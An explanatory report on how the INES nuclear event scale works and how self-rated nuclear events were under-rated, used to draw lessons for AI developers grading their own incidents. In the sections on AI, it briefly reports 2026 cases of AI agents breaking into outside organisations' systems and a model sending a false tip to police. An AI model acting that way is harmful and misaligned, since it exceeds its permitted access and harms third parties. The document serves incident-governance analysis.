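# Self-rated nuclear events and what they teach about AI developers grading their own incidents

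## What nuclear self-rating is and why it bears on AI

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is a scale from 0 to 7 that countries use to tell the public how serious a nuclear or radiation event was. It is a system of self-rating, because each country rates the events on its own territory, and the rating is decided by a party responsible for the event or by that party's own government. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are now in a similar position. When one of their models does damage or acts outside its instructions, the company usually makes the first judgement of how serious the event was, and often the only one. Nuclear authorities have worked with self-rating since 1990, and both their successes and their failures bear on how far AI developers can grade themselves.

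### The scale and its origins

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, maintains INES. The agency's statute, which came into force in 1957, commits it to spreading the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. The IAEA also issues safety standards, but national regulators license and inspect nuclear plants.

Officials began to want a public severity scale in the 1980s, after several nuclear accidents had drawn press attention around the world. The worst was the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union. They wanted something like the existing earthquake scales, so that the same event would sound equally serious in every country, as the IAEA explains in *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). France went first, when a national advisory council began testing a scale in spring 1988, according to a history by ASN,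 the French nuclear safety authority. Japan had a similar scale. The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a branch of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), then convened a group of experts who drew on both scales and completed INES in 1990.

At first the scale applied only to nuclear power plants. The two agencies later extended it to other civil nuclear sites, to transport, and to radiation sources in hospitals and industry. It still excludes military applications, security breaches, and deliberate attempts to expose people to radiation.

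The designers meant each level of the scale to represent events about ten times as severe as the level below. They also wanted a clear distance between Chernobyl and anything smaller, which is why the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States is rated two levels lower. Levels 1 to 3 are called "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 "accidents". The table gives the official names, with examples taken mostly from ASN's history.

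| Level | Official name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | An event that causes a single death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989: a fire damaged the reactor's cooling system |
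| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006: a reactor's emergency power supply failed |
| 1 | Anomaly | More than a hundred a year in France |
| 0 | Below scale (no safety significance) | Also more than a hundred a year in France |

Level 3 is called a "serious incident," which is easy to confuse with the same term in the European Union's AI Act, where it means an event that a company must report because of its harms.

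Many events on the scale hurt nobody. Nuclear plants use several independent layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth, so that one failure does not cause harm. If some layers fail and the rest hold, the event is a near miss, but it can still receive a level. At Forsmark the power came back after a few hours, while water still covered the reactor core.

Use of the scale is voluntary. Each participating country appoints an INES National Officer, who checks its ratings and passes them to the IAEA. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2010 statement for the scale's twentieth anniversary, reports that 69 countries had adopted it. Almost 80 countries now have National Officers, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* web page. The IAEA encourages the officers, but cannot require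 them, to share every event at level 2 or above, and any event that attracts international interest, within 24 hours if possible.

The IAEA also advises against using INES levels to compare plants or countries. In its annual report for 2024, ASN calls a level "an over-simplification" and says that the number of recorded events depends on how faithfully operators notify them. A plant with many level 1 events may be badly run, or its operator may just be candid. Counts of the incidents that AI companies publish are ambiguous in the same way.

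### Noticing, rating, reporting and investigating

After an event, an organisation has to notice that it happened, judge how severe it was, tell an authority, and find out why it happened. Assigning an INES level is only the second of these tasks. People often confuse the four, and even specialists do so. ONR's *The Role of the UK International Nuclear & Radiological Event Scale* (2021), a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, introduces INES as "a notification system", but the IAEA's manual stresses that sharing INES ratings "is not a formal reporting system".

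France separates the duty to report a nuclear event from the event's rating on INES. The electricity company EDF detects and analyses several hundred anomalies a year at each of its reactors and handles most of them internally. The law requires it to notify the regulator, ASN, of the "significant events" among them, normally within two working days, and to report within two months on its analysis and the steps it will take to prevent a repeat. The duty to notify depends on an event's causes and its actual or potential consequences. German operators have reported events under national criteria since 1975, fifteen years before INES existed. They now also classify the same events on INES, as the German nuclear safety portal explains in *Classification of reportable events*.

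The separation matters because a plant can report an event quickly and investigate it well, yet detect it late and rate it too low. In an invented example, a technician at a nuclear plant finds that a backup cooling pump has had no power for nine days. The shift manager phones the regulator within the hour. The plant then proposes level 0, arguing that the main pumps ran throughout and nobody was harmed, although the published criteria would put the loss of that backup at level 1. Over the next six weeks, its engineers trace the fault to a mislabelled switch and find the same wrong label on two other pumps.

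A newspaper that sees only the level 0 will conclude that nothing much happened, but the regulator can correct the level because it has the telephone call and, later, the engineers' findings. If the plant had instead correctly rated the event at level 1 in an internal file and told nobody, no one outside could have checked the rating or learned from it. Under-rating (giving an event a lower level than the criteria and the known facts support) is therefore easier to correct than failing to report, and no one can correct the record of an event that nobody noticed.

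The same distinctions apply to AI. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) treat definition, classification, monitoring, reporting and analysis as separate stages, each with its own weaknesses. On how incidents are noticed, they cite a study of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, raised 38.3% of the incidents. They also find no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which mature high-risk industries collect routinely.

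Treating detection and reporting as separate steps makes it clearer where a delay occurred. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes how a model developed by Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Based on those dates, nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, so a stricter reporting deadline would have changed little.

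### Who the "self" is

In nuclear power, "self-rating" only partly means that operators rate their own events, and the arrangement differs from country to country.

In Britain the company that holds the site licence determines the INES level. The National Officer, an inspector at the regulator, has the final say and may impose a different level as a last resort. For transport events the regulator often does the rating itself, because many hauliers and shippers lack the technical knowledge. German operators propose a level and the national INES officer reviews it, according to *The BASE's Incident Registration Centre*. France works in a similar way. At the Dampierre plant, EDF gave a provisional level 1 (a rating that stands until the facts are settled) to a refuelling error that had put 113 fuel elements in the wrong positions. EDF then found that under different conditions the error could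 have set off the first stages of an unplanned chain reaction. It proposed level 2 and ASN reclassified the event, the trade journal NEI Magazine reported.

In the United States, the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), does not require plants to classify events on INES. Under the NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026), its own staff rate the events that plants report and send any at level 2 or above to the IAEA. When the country joined the scale in 1992, the NRC planned to rate only the more serious events at power plants, and to wait about a week after each had ended before assigning a level. It now rates almost all kinds of events, but not medical ones, and its offices usually have 48 hours to propose a level.

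For the IAEA, the "self" in self-rating is the state. Whoever rates an event at home, a government-appointed National Officer submits the result. An IAEA advisory committee reviews the events that countries post and tells the National Officer if it thinks a level is wrong, but the decision stays in the country where the event took place.

The IAEA has never prescribed who should rate events. *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* (2014), its guidance for national authorities, states that there is "no one answer" and describes a compromise between knowledge and trust. The operator probably understands the event best but may be the party the public trusts least while it is unfolding. According to the guidance, when the operator and the regulator use INES to settle how serious an event was, the operator may feel pressure to rate it too low and the regulator to rate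 it too high. The pressure on operators grows when managers treat levels as a measure of performance. The agency's list of good practices includes having the operator propose a level, using staff who do not run the plant, and having the regulator agree to every rating, even at levels 0 and 1.

An AI developer usually has no such counterpart. Sidhu and colleagues find that laws and standards place the main responsibility for monitoring AI systems on the organisations that develop, provide or deploy them, and that the field has no standard way to classify incidents. A developer that "rates" an event is therefore usually deciding whether it crosses a statutory threshold, which internal category it falls into, or how alarming to make the announcement, rather than choosing a number on a public scale. Public authorities can question what a company tells them, but there is no rating on an agreed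 scale for them to correct.

The comparison with AI developers has limits. In Britain, France and Germany a public authority reviews the operator's rating, so good ratings there don't show that operators would rate honestly without review. The failures also need careful interpretation, because a government that plays down an accident may be protecting a national industry or its reputation abroad, while a company has to think about lawsuits and customers. Both have a reason to rate low, but a remedy that works for one may not work for the other.

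### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into the systems of outside organisations, in several cases during tests. No common rule set out what AI companies had to disclose. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month before it told the Australian government about one breach, and that Google took nearly two months to tell the public about another. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, along with a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

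After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, uses the case to argue that present rules do not reliably ensure that incidents are reported, independently investigated or learned from. According to the brief, the public learned of recent incidents from outside researchers, the AI firms, the companies their agents had breached and government testers.

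### How far the nuclear analogy reaches

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Critics of the comparison usually object that AI is software and hard to monitor, that it develops much faster than institutions respond, that private companies dominate it, and that governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on those of the bomb after Hiroshima. Many of the works conclude that copying any single nuclear institution would be a mistake. Hatz accepts the differences but finds the comparison useful even without close similarity, because it provides concepts and warnings about approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

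Most of that literature concerns weapons, treaties and rivalry between states. Self-rating belongs to a smaller, newer part on safety regulation within countries, which Hatz describes as quite optimistic. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), for example, takes as its model the American rule that nuclear plants must report events that could have led to harm, even if they came nowhere near it. In 2024 one utility told the NRC that a secondary containment, one of the barriers that hold radioactive material in, had not worked for eight hours. Bhardwaj draws a different lesson from the industry in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article of October 2026. Bhardwaj thinks that AI firms are hostages of one another, since one firm's recklessness pushes the rest to follow, and that they could copy how nuclear companies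 learned to regulate themselves.

Some of the standard objections are weaker when applied to a severity scale. INES involves no inspections and no control over materials, so the difficulty of policing software doesn't prevent anyone from adopting something like it for AI. That difficulty still matters when checking whether a rating is true. Neighbouring countries can measure a large release of radioactivity for themselves, whereas the evidence of what an AI agent did is mostly in logs that the developer holds, unless the agent has left traces on somebody else's system.

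The lack of agreement about risk matters more here than elsewhere. The experts who built INES had Chernobyl to mark the top of the scale and Three Mile Island to place below it. AI has had no comparable accident, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a given breach belongs near the bottom of a scale or in the middle. INES also leaves out security events. A scale for AI would have to include them, because many of the AI incidents of 2026 were, from the victim's side, intrusions into computer systems.

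The remaining difficulty is speed. The IAEA considers it good practice to settle a final INES rating within six months. By then an AI developer may have replaced the model, whereas a reactor will still be there.

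## How a nuclear event gets its level

In every country that uses INES, raters follow the same IAEA user's manual. They apply up to three criteria: harm to people and the environment, damage to radiological barriers and controls inside the plant, and loss of defence in depth. Each criterion gives a level, and the highest becomes the event's level. The level for melted fuel therefore stands even if nobody outside the plant received a significant dose.

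The rating describes an event in hindsight, and the IAEA advises governments not to use it to decide whether to evacuate people. An evacuation doesn't raise the level either, because authorities sometimes order one as a precaution.

### Harm to people and the environment

Raters measure the harm from smaller events by the radiation doses that people received. A level based on doses alone could understate how serious a large accident was, because a prompt evacuation may keep everyone's dose low even after a huge release. Levels 4 to 7 therefore also have thresholds for the amount of radioactive material that escaped.

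Raters express that amount in terabecquerels of iodine-131. A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second, and iodine-131 is usually among the more harmful substances in a release from a reactor. Other substances do more or less harm for the same number of decays, so the rater multiplies the amount of each by a factor before adding them up. The factor is 40 for caesium-137, 20 for strontium-90, 10,000 for plutonium-239 and 0.02 for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.

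Each factor is the dose an adult would get from the substance divided by the dose from the same activity of iodine-131. The dose has two parts, one from breathing the substance in and one from 50 years of exposure to ground on which it has settled. For caesium-137 the parts are 12.9 and 195 units. The total for iodine-131 is 5.14, so the factor for caesium is (12.9 + 195) ÷ 5.14, or about 40. Nearly all of the caesium dose comes from the ground, where caesium persists for decades. The calculation leaves out food, on the assumption that authorities will keep contaminated food away from people.

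The table shows the thresholds with examples from the manual, which the IAEA took from real accidents and altered slightly.

| Level | Release (terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent) | Example and its total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tens to about 500 | Overheated fuel at a power station: 42 |
| 5 | About 500 to 5,000 | Fire in a graphite reactor, as at Windscale, England, in 1957: 1,300 to 2,300 |
| 6 | About 5,000 to 50,000 | Explosion of a waste tank, as at Kyshtym: 20,500 |
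| 7 | More than about 50,000 | Reactor explosion and fire, as at Chernobyl: 5.4 million |

The round numbers are only suggestions, meant to help countries rate events consistently. The formal definitions use phrases such as "hundreds to thousands" because early estimates of a release are rough. Level 7 has no upper limit, and the release in the Chernobyl example is about 100 times the threshold for that level.

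In the level 4 example, police evacuated everyone within two kilometres and nobody received more than 1 millisievert, a small dose. Based on doses alone, the event would have been rated level 0.

The dose thresholds start lower on the scale. An event is at least level 2 if it exposes a worker to more than the annual legal limit or a member of the public to more than 10 millisieverts. An event that causes a radiation burn is at least level 3, and one that causes a death is at least level 4. The level rises by one if ten or more people receive a dose above a threshold, and by two if a hundred or more do. For deaths and injuries, it rises by one if more than three people are affected and by two if more than 30 are.

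In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, two people took a radioactive source from the former premises of a radiotherapy clinic and broke it open. Four people died. The amount that escaped was about a hundredth of what level 4 requires, so the deaths determined the rating. Up to three deaths would have made the event level 4, and the fourth made it level 5.

### Damage inside the plant

The criterion for barriers and controls applies only at sites that hold enough radioactive material for a release at level 5 or above. It covers accidents like the one at Three Mile Island. In the manual's account, more than a tenth of the fuel melted but the containment stayed intact, and nobody off the site could have received more than 0.8 millisieverts. The harm off the site would not have justified any level, and the criterion for defence in depth goes no higher than level 3. The event gets level 5 because more than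 a few per cent of the fuel melted.

Level 4 applies when more than about 0.1% of the radioactive material in a reactor core escapes from the fuel, even if it goes no further. In one example, about 200 of a reactor's 3,400 fuel rods failed and released about 0.06% of the core's radioactive material into the cooling water. That event is level 0 under this criterion, but it would be rated higher under the criterion for defence in depth.

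Levels 2 and 3 cover large spills and high radiation inside the plant. An event is level 2 if the dose rate exceeds 50 millisieverts an hour in an area that staff can enter without a special permit, and level 3 if it exceeds 1,000 there, even if no one was present.

### Defence in depth

Raters use the defence-in-depth criterion to distinguish near misses by how close they came to an accident. If they looked only at actual harm, every near miss would get level 0. A near miss can get at most level 3 under this criterion, because the accident did not happen.

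The manual has separate versions of the method for radiation sources and their transport, for reactors producing power, and for other sites, including reactors that are shut down. The last version is the easiest to follow.

The rater begins with the worst accident that was physically possible at that kind of operation if every relevant protection had failed, whether or not the plant's own safety analysis considered it. If that accident would reach levels 5 to 7, the event can be rated level 3 at most. If it would reach only level 3 or 4, as when the danger is a fatal dose to one worker, the maximum is level 2. If it would reach a lower level, the maximum is level 1.

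Next the rater counts the independent layers of protection that still worked. A layer may be a physical barrier, an automatic system or a procedure, and it should fail no more than about once in every hundred times it is needed. Independence matters more than the number of devices. Two pumps that can each do the whole job count as two layers, unless both depend on a single power supply. Two alarms connected to one automatic lock count as one layer. Several systems that all need the same operator to respond in time may also count as one. The rater then uses the table to find a basic level.

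| Layers still working | Worst case at levels 5–7 | Worst case at levels 3–4 | Worst case at levels 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The table has exceptions. An event gets a basic level of 0 if the plant expected that kind of disturbance and all its protections worked, or if a protection was weakened but stayed within authorised limits. A single remaining layer, such as a strong vessel or a very long time to act, can also be enough for level 0 if it is exceptionally reliable.

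An event's level can depend on how much time staff have to respond. In one pair of examples, faulty pressure sensors close the valves on a shut-down reactor's only cooling line. The operators reopen the valves, and temperatures stay within limits. When this happens a week after shutdown, with the cooling circuit open and flooded, the staff have at least ten hours and several ways of adding water, so the event gets level 0. When it happens soon after shutdown, they have about an hour and depend on both valves reopening, so it gets level 3.

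Reactors producing power have more standard safety analyses, so the manual can be more specific. The rater considers whether something, such as a loss of grid power, forced the safety systems to act, and how often the plant's designers expected it to happen. "Expected" events have a yearly chance above one in a hundred, "possible" ones between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand, and "unlikely" ones below one in ten thousand. The rater then judges how well the safety systems could have coped.

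Suppose a reactor has four diesel generators in case the grid fails. If one generator fails a routine test while the others work, the event gets level 0. If staff discover that all four have been out of action for a month, the event would probably get level 3 because grid failures are fairly common, even though the grid never failed during that month. An unlikely event still gets level 2 if every safety system works perfectly, because the plant was supposed to prevent such an event.

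Finally, the rater can raise the basic level by one for additional factors: a common cause that could disable several protections at once, inadequate procedures, or signs of a poor safety culture, such as breaking operating limits without approval or repeating an earlier mistake. The rater must not count a weakness twice. The level rises by only one however many factors apply, and never above the maximum for that kind of operation. The maximum is only for events in which one more failure, or one more event of a kind expected at the plant, would have caused an accident.

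In the manual's account of an event like Forsmark, the raters applied one of these factors. Two of the four backup supplies failed after a voltage surge. The table for power reactors allows level 1 or 2 for this, and the raters chose 1 because all the cooling systems were available. They then raised the rating to 2 because the same surge could easily have disabled all four supplies.

Of the three criteria, defence in depth is the least suited to self-rating. An outsider can check a release or a dose with instruments, but checking a count of safety layers requires knowing how the plant's systems depend on one another and how quickly its staff could have acted, and the operator knows both best. Safety culture is even more awkward to rate, because the operator has to decide whether an event reflects badly on its own management. The IAEA wants an immediate judgement on this rather than a long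 inquiry, and advises a provisional rating if the answer has to wait for an investigation.

The method also takes the plant's approved design largely for granted. The IAEA explains in its guidance for national authorities, *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), that the scale measures how far an event weakened that design, not whether the design was good enough, so a low level does not show that a plant is well designed.

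### A worked rating

In one of the IAEA's examples, a reactor had been out of operation for about 16 months. Its fuel gave off very little heat but still needed cooling. Staff doing inappropriate maintenance cut the power to part of the protection system while the alternative supply was already disconnected. Valves on the cooling line closed automatically and cooling stopped. The water in the reactor vessel warmed by about 0.3°C an hour, or roughly 2°C in total, before staff restored cooling about six hours later.

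Nobody received a radiation dose and no radioactive material escaped, so the event is level 0 on the criteria for actual harm and damage. Under defence in depth, it can be rated no higher than level 3, because the worst case for a shut-down power reactor is level 5 to 7.

The plant had lost its normal cooling, but the water was warming so slowly that staff had time for many different remedies. The manual treats that time as a highly reliable layer of protection, which gives a basic level of 0. An ordinary single layer would have given level 3. The maintenance had also taken the reactor outside its operating limits, which adds one level and makes the final rating level 1.

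The IAEA then considers the same event with hotter fuel. The staff would have had much less time, and only two ordinary layers would have remained: restoring the power, and restoring cooling by other means. Two layers give level 2, and the faulty maintenance would not raise the rating to level 3, because one more failure would still not have caused an accident.

A rater who wanted a low result could therefore get one by overestimating the time available, without hiding the closed valves or the six hours. Only someone with the plant's figures for heat and water could show that the estimate was wrong.

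### From the plant to the IAEA

The person who notices an event is usually the best one to report it first, and that report doesn't need to include a level. The IAEA wants it to be factual and complete enough for someone else to rate the event, and advises countries not to delay informing the public while they decide on the level. For example, an early statement that an event will be no higher than level 2 can prevent rumours.

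If the facts are still uncertain, the country can issue a provisional rating. The IAEA's advice on how to choose one has changed. Under the 2008 edition of the manual, if a large release is possible but has not happened, the provisional level will probably reflect only what has happened so far. The 2014 guidance, which draws on lessons from the Fukushima accident, recommends basing the level on the best judgement of the final outcome. The older approach is easier to justify from evidence, but it produces low levels early in a worsening accident and then a series of increases. The IAEA warns that raising or lowering a rating damages trust.

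The National Officer can post an event on the IAEA's website with only a provisional rating. The IAEA suggests posting within 24 hours if the event is at level 2 or above or is of international public interest. In Britain, the 24 hours start when the operator notifies the National Officer, according to ONR's *The Role of the UK International Nuclear & Radiological Event Scale (INES) National Officer* (2021), so a fast posting doesn't show how long the operator took to notice or report the event. Treaties and national laws impose separate duties to notify.

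For each event, the National Officer fills in a form with the facts, the level and the reasons for it. The form lets other countries' National Officers follow the reasoning and ask questions. The public can read the event's description and level, but only registered users can see the form, so outsiders who doubt a level usually cannot see how many layers of protection the rater counted.

When an event involves several countries, only one submits the form. For a transport accident that does harm, the IAEA suggests that the country where the harm occurred submit it. If the only fault was in the packaging or paperwork, the IAEA suggests the country that sent the package, which is also the country whose controls failed.

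### Britain, the United States and France

Britain has set out in detail how its National Officer can overrule an operator. This role is separate from ONR's ordinary regulatory duties. Site inspectors do not set levels, but they can raise concerns with the officer.

The officer checks a sample of event reports and challenges ratings that lack a good justification. Using an ONR template letter, the officer first asks the company to explain its rating within two weeks. The officer then rates the event independently, with advice from ONR's specialists. If the two ratings differ, the officer sends a second template letter, which states the intention to change the level and gives the company seven days to object. To impose a level over the company's objection, the officer must consult the company and the chief nuclear inspector, and give advance notice to the government department for energy.

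The British officer has more control over an event's level than over its publication abroad, which other officials can delay or prevent. Before an event at a licensed site goes on the IAEA's website, the officer checks the text with the lead investigator, and with lawyers if a prosecution is possible. The energy department or the defence ministry also reviews the facts beforehand. If an environmental regulator wants to post an event involving a lost radiation source, all interested parties must agree, whatever the event's level.

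In the United States, NRC staff rate events themselves, so there is no operator's proposal to overrule. According to the NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* page, plants do not have to use INES when they notify outside authorities.

Under this arrangement, an operator can't choose a flattering level, but the NRC still depends on the plant for much of what it knows about the event. The independent rating also draws on less of the detailed knowledge of safety systems that leads the IAEA to prefer a proposal from the operator.

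In France, the operator proposes a level and the regulator, ASN, decides, as in the Dampierre case. EDF's duty to notify ASN of significant events does not depend on INES, so the company cannot keep an event from ASN by proposing a low level.

The three countries differ mainly in who makes the first judgement. In all three, a public official makes the final decision and can demand information from the operator. The British and French systems also produce two judgements to compare, the operator's and the regulator's, and a large gap between them may be a warning about the operator.

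### What the IAEA can do about a doubtful rating

The IAEA can influence ratings by publishing the criteria, training raters and bringing the National Officers together every two years. Its advisory committee can tell a National Officer that a posted level looks wrong. A National Officer can also ask the IAEA how to interpret the manual, but ONR warns that this can take a long time and helps only with points of principle, not with the rating of a particular event.

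The agency cannot impose a different level, however. If a National Officer rejects the committee's advice, the country's rating stands.

Under-rating can also keep an event from reaching the committee. If a country rates an event level 1 when it deserves level 2, and the event has not attracted interest abroad, the country has no reason to post it and the committee never sees the mistake. Under British procedure, the National Officer takes no further action after reviewing an event at level 0 or 1.

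The line between levels 1 and 2 therefore most needs checking within the country. The IAEA considers it good practice for the National Officer to regularly review ratings at levels 0 and 1 and to question specific events. It also warns against long arguments over whether an event is level 0 or level 1, because the message to the public should be much the same either way.

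## Where nuclear self-rating has gone wrong

A country can rate a nuclear event too low, or fail to rate it, for three reasons, and better information removes only the first. The raters may not yet know what happened. They may know the facts but judge them leniently, perhaps because a low level suits them. Or somebody may hide the event, so that nobody rates it.

The table lists events whose level rose, or whose seriousness officials recognised late.

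| Event | First judgement | Later level | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shika, Japan, June 1999 | None, because nobody reported it | 2, in 2007 | The regulator ordered companies to search old records |
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria, 1998 | Level 1 | 2, after an inquiry in late May | The regulator found breaches of procedure |
| Valve fault in 12 French reactors | Level 1, notified 12 March 2001 | 2, on 27 April 2001 | The regulator decided to re-rate it |
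| Dampierre, France, 2001 | Level 1, in April | 2, after studies in September | The regulator asked for more analysis |
| Philippsburg, Germany, August 2001 | Safe enough to keep running | 2, by October 2001 | Officials began to apply a stricter test |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | Level 3, on 11 March | 7, on 12 April | A second official body estimated the release |

The list can't show how often ratings are too low, because an under-rating that nobody challenges looks just like a correct rating.

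### Fukushima in 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami then flooded its backup generators. The batteries ran out within hours, and the instruments stopped working. That afternoon the plant's owner, TEPCO, told the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), that the emergency systems could no longer pump water into the reactors. The NISA director responsible for provisional ratings of events at power reactors reported the event to the IAEA as level 3, the highest level available for a loss of defence in depth.

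The director raised the level to 4 on 12 March, after radiation readings suggested that more than 0.1% of a core's radioactive material had escaped from the fuel. A hydrogen explosion the same day pointed to something worse, since hydrogen forms when overheated fuel reacts with steam. But level 5 requires more than a few per cent of the material to have escaped from the fuel, and the director had no data to prove that. On 14 and 15 March TEPCO reported damage to tens of per cent of the fuel in three reactors. The director did not use these figures either, reasoning that the amount of damaged fuel doesn't show how much material has escaped. After more explosions and a sharp rise in radiation at the site, NISA announced level 5 on 18 March.

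NISA announced level 7 on 12 April. METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a notice from the economy ministry to which NISA belonged, gives the two estimates of released radioactivity behind the change. NISA based its estimate on computer models of the damaged reactors. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate official body, worked backwards from radioactivity measured in the environment. NISA converted both estimates into iodine-131 equivalent, multiplying the caesium figures by 40 as the INES manual prescribes.

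| Estimate (terabecquerels) | Iodine-131 | Caesium-137 | Total in iodine-131 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISA | 130,000 | 6,100 | 370,000 |
| Nuclear Safety Commission | 150,000 | 12,000 | 630,000 |
| Chernobyl, for comparison | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 5,200,000 |

NISA raised its total to 770,000 terabecquerels in June, and the commission lowered its own to 570,000 in August. TEPCO later estimated the March releases at about 500,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 10,000 of caesium-137, or roughly 900,000 in total by the same conversion. All these totals are far above the level 7 threshold of about 50,000.

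NISA also began treating reactors 1, 2 and 3 as one event, after giving each a separate level 5 rating, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011). A fourth reactor, where the pool for used fuel had lost cooling, kept its separate level 3. The change of criterion mattered more than the merger. The level 5 ratings were based on damage to the fuel, which cannot justify a rating above 5 however much fuel melts, so only an estimate of the release could justify a 6 or a 7.

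### How much of the delay uncertainty explains

Fukushima's rating took 32 days to go from 3 to 7. Uncertainty is a good explanation for the delay in the first days, because without instruments nobody could know how much fuel had melted or how much material was escaping. The IAEA uses Fukushima as an example in its 2014 guidance and concludes that the correct level in those first days could have been anything from 3 to 7.

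Even so, NISA reported the bottom of that range as if it were the actual rating. The IAEA suggests that a country in this position rate the event "at least Level 3" and later, once it is clear that fuel has melted, "at least Level 5". NISA had enough information to give both ratings. An "at least" rating also prepares the public for an increase much better than a single provisional number does.

Uncertainty is a weaker explanation for the six days at level 4. The director was waiting for evidence of how much material had escaped from the fuel, but the IAEA points out that this cannot be measured directly. It now advises countries to prefer level 5 to level 4 once they are reasonably confident that cooling has failed across the fuel. On the afternoon of 12 March, a deputy head of NISA had already told reporters that a core meltdown seemed to be under way, so the agency was publicly describing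 a more serious accident than its rating indicated.

After that press conference, the prime minister's office was worried about what NISA had said and asked to see information before the agency released it. NISA's head told the press staff to get the office's approval. There is no evidence that this influenced the INES level, which the director set using the manual. But the agency was rating the accident while its public statements about it were under political supervision.

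The last 25 days, when the rating stayed at level 5, are the hardest to explain by uncertainty. On 17 March the director had asked a technical support organisation, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, to model the reactors. Its provisional results were enough to calculate the total release, but the director refused to base a rating on them because so many readings from the plant were missing. In early April the Nuclear Safety Commission prepared to publish its own estimate, which was above the threshold for level 7. A government adviser who had worked on that estimate took it to NISA and proposed that the agency issue a new rating. The director then re-examined the model's results and found that they also implied a release of several hundred thousand terabecquerels. The modellers still advised against using the figure, but this time the director accepted it.

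The modellers were right that their figure was imprecise, but a rating needs much less precision than a scientific estimate. NISA's published total was more than seven times the threshold, so the true release could have been a seventh of the estimate and the accident would still have been at level 7. The director had better grounds for confidence in April, when two different methods agreed, and that justifies part of the wait. But NISA finally acted because another official body had its own figure and was about to publish, not because of any new measurement from inside the plant. An AI developer that investigates its own model often holds the only evidence, and then nobody else can produce a second estimate.

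The delay probably did little to slow the evacuation, because Japan did not base evacuation decisions on INES. On 11 April, the day before the upgrade, the government announced new evacuation areas beyond 20 kilometres based on projected radiation doses. The late rating mainly confused people about what was happening. After the rating rose by two levels, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan felt it had to explain, in its *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident*, that conditions at the plant had not changed and that radiation around it was gradually falling.

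### What outsiders said about Fukushima

Foreign experts gave higher levels much earlier. France's regulator, ASN, rated the accident at "five or six" on Monday 14 March and at six the next day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *French nuclear agency now rates Japan accident at 6*. Japan's official level was still 4. ASN's president, André-Claude Lacoste, told reporters the accident now lay between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Lacoste later recalled in an interview for ASN's history series that the media repeated the French level and that regulators abroad treated it as authoritative.

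ASN had no access to the plant, and its rating was also too low, by one level. It was still closer to the final rating than any Japan announced before 12 April. ASN could judge the accident by what must follow when three reactors lose their cooling, while NISA waited for data that would satisfy each of the manual's criteria.

The IAEA drew a different lesson, and in its 2014 guidance it strongly recommends that other countries refrain from "second guessing" the rating of an accident abroad. It offers them a draft statement expressing confidence that the country concerned will issue a level as soon as it can. The agency's worry is reasonable, since conflicting levels from several governments during an emergency would confuse people who need clear instructions. At Fukushima, however, following this advice would have deprived the public of the most accurate rating then available. One good guess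 doesn't prove that outsiders usually rate accidents better, but it is a reason not to discourage them from publishing a rating with their reasoning.

### Known facts, lenient judgement

The raters at Fukushima lacked facts, but ten years earlier the operator of the Philippsburg plant in south-west Germany had the important facts within weeks and decided that they did not matter much.

Philippsburg's second reactor had four pairs of tanks holding water mixed with boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps stop a chain reaction. If a pipe broke, pumps would send this water into the reactor. The operating manual required 2,200 parts per million of boron. In August 2001 staff filled the tanks wrongly during refuelling and restarted the reactor with too little boron in three of the four pairs. They noticed about two weeks later, then spent a week and a half correcting the mixture while the reactor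 kept running. NEI Magazine reported that the reactor shut down on 8 October, after it emerged that the tanks had also been short of water during the restart. State regulators put the event at level 2, and the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive critical of nuclear power, lists both the boron problem and the water shortage at that level.

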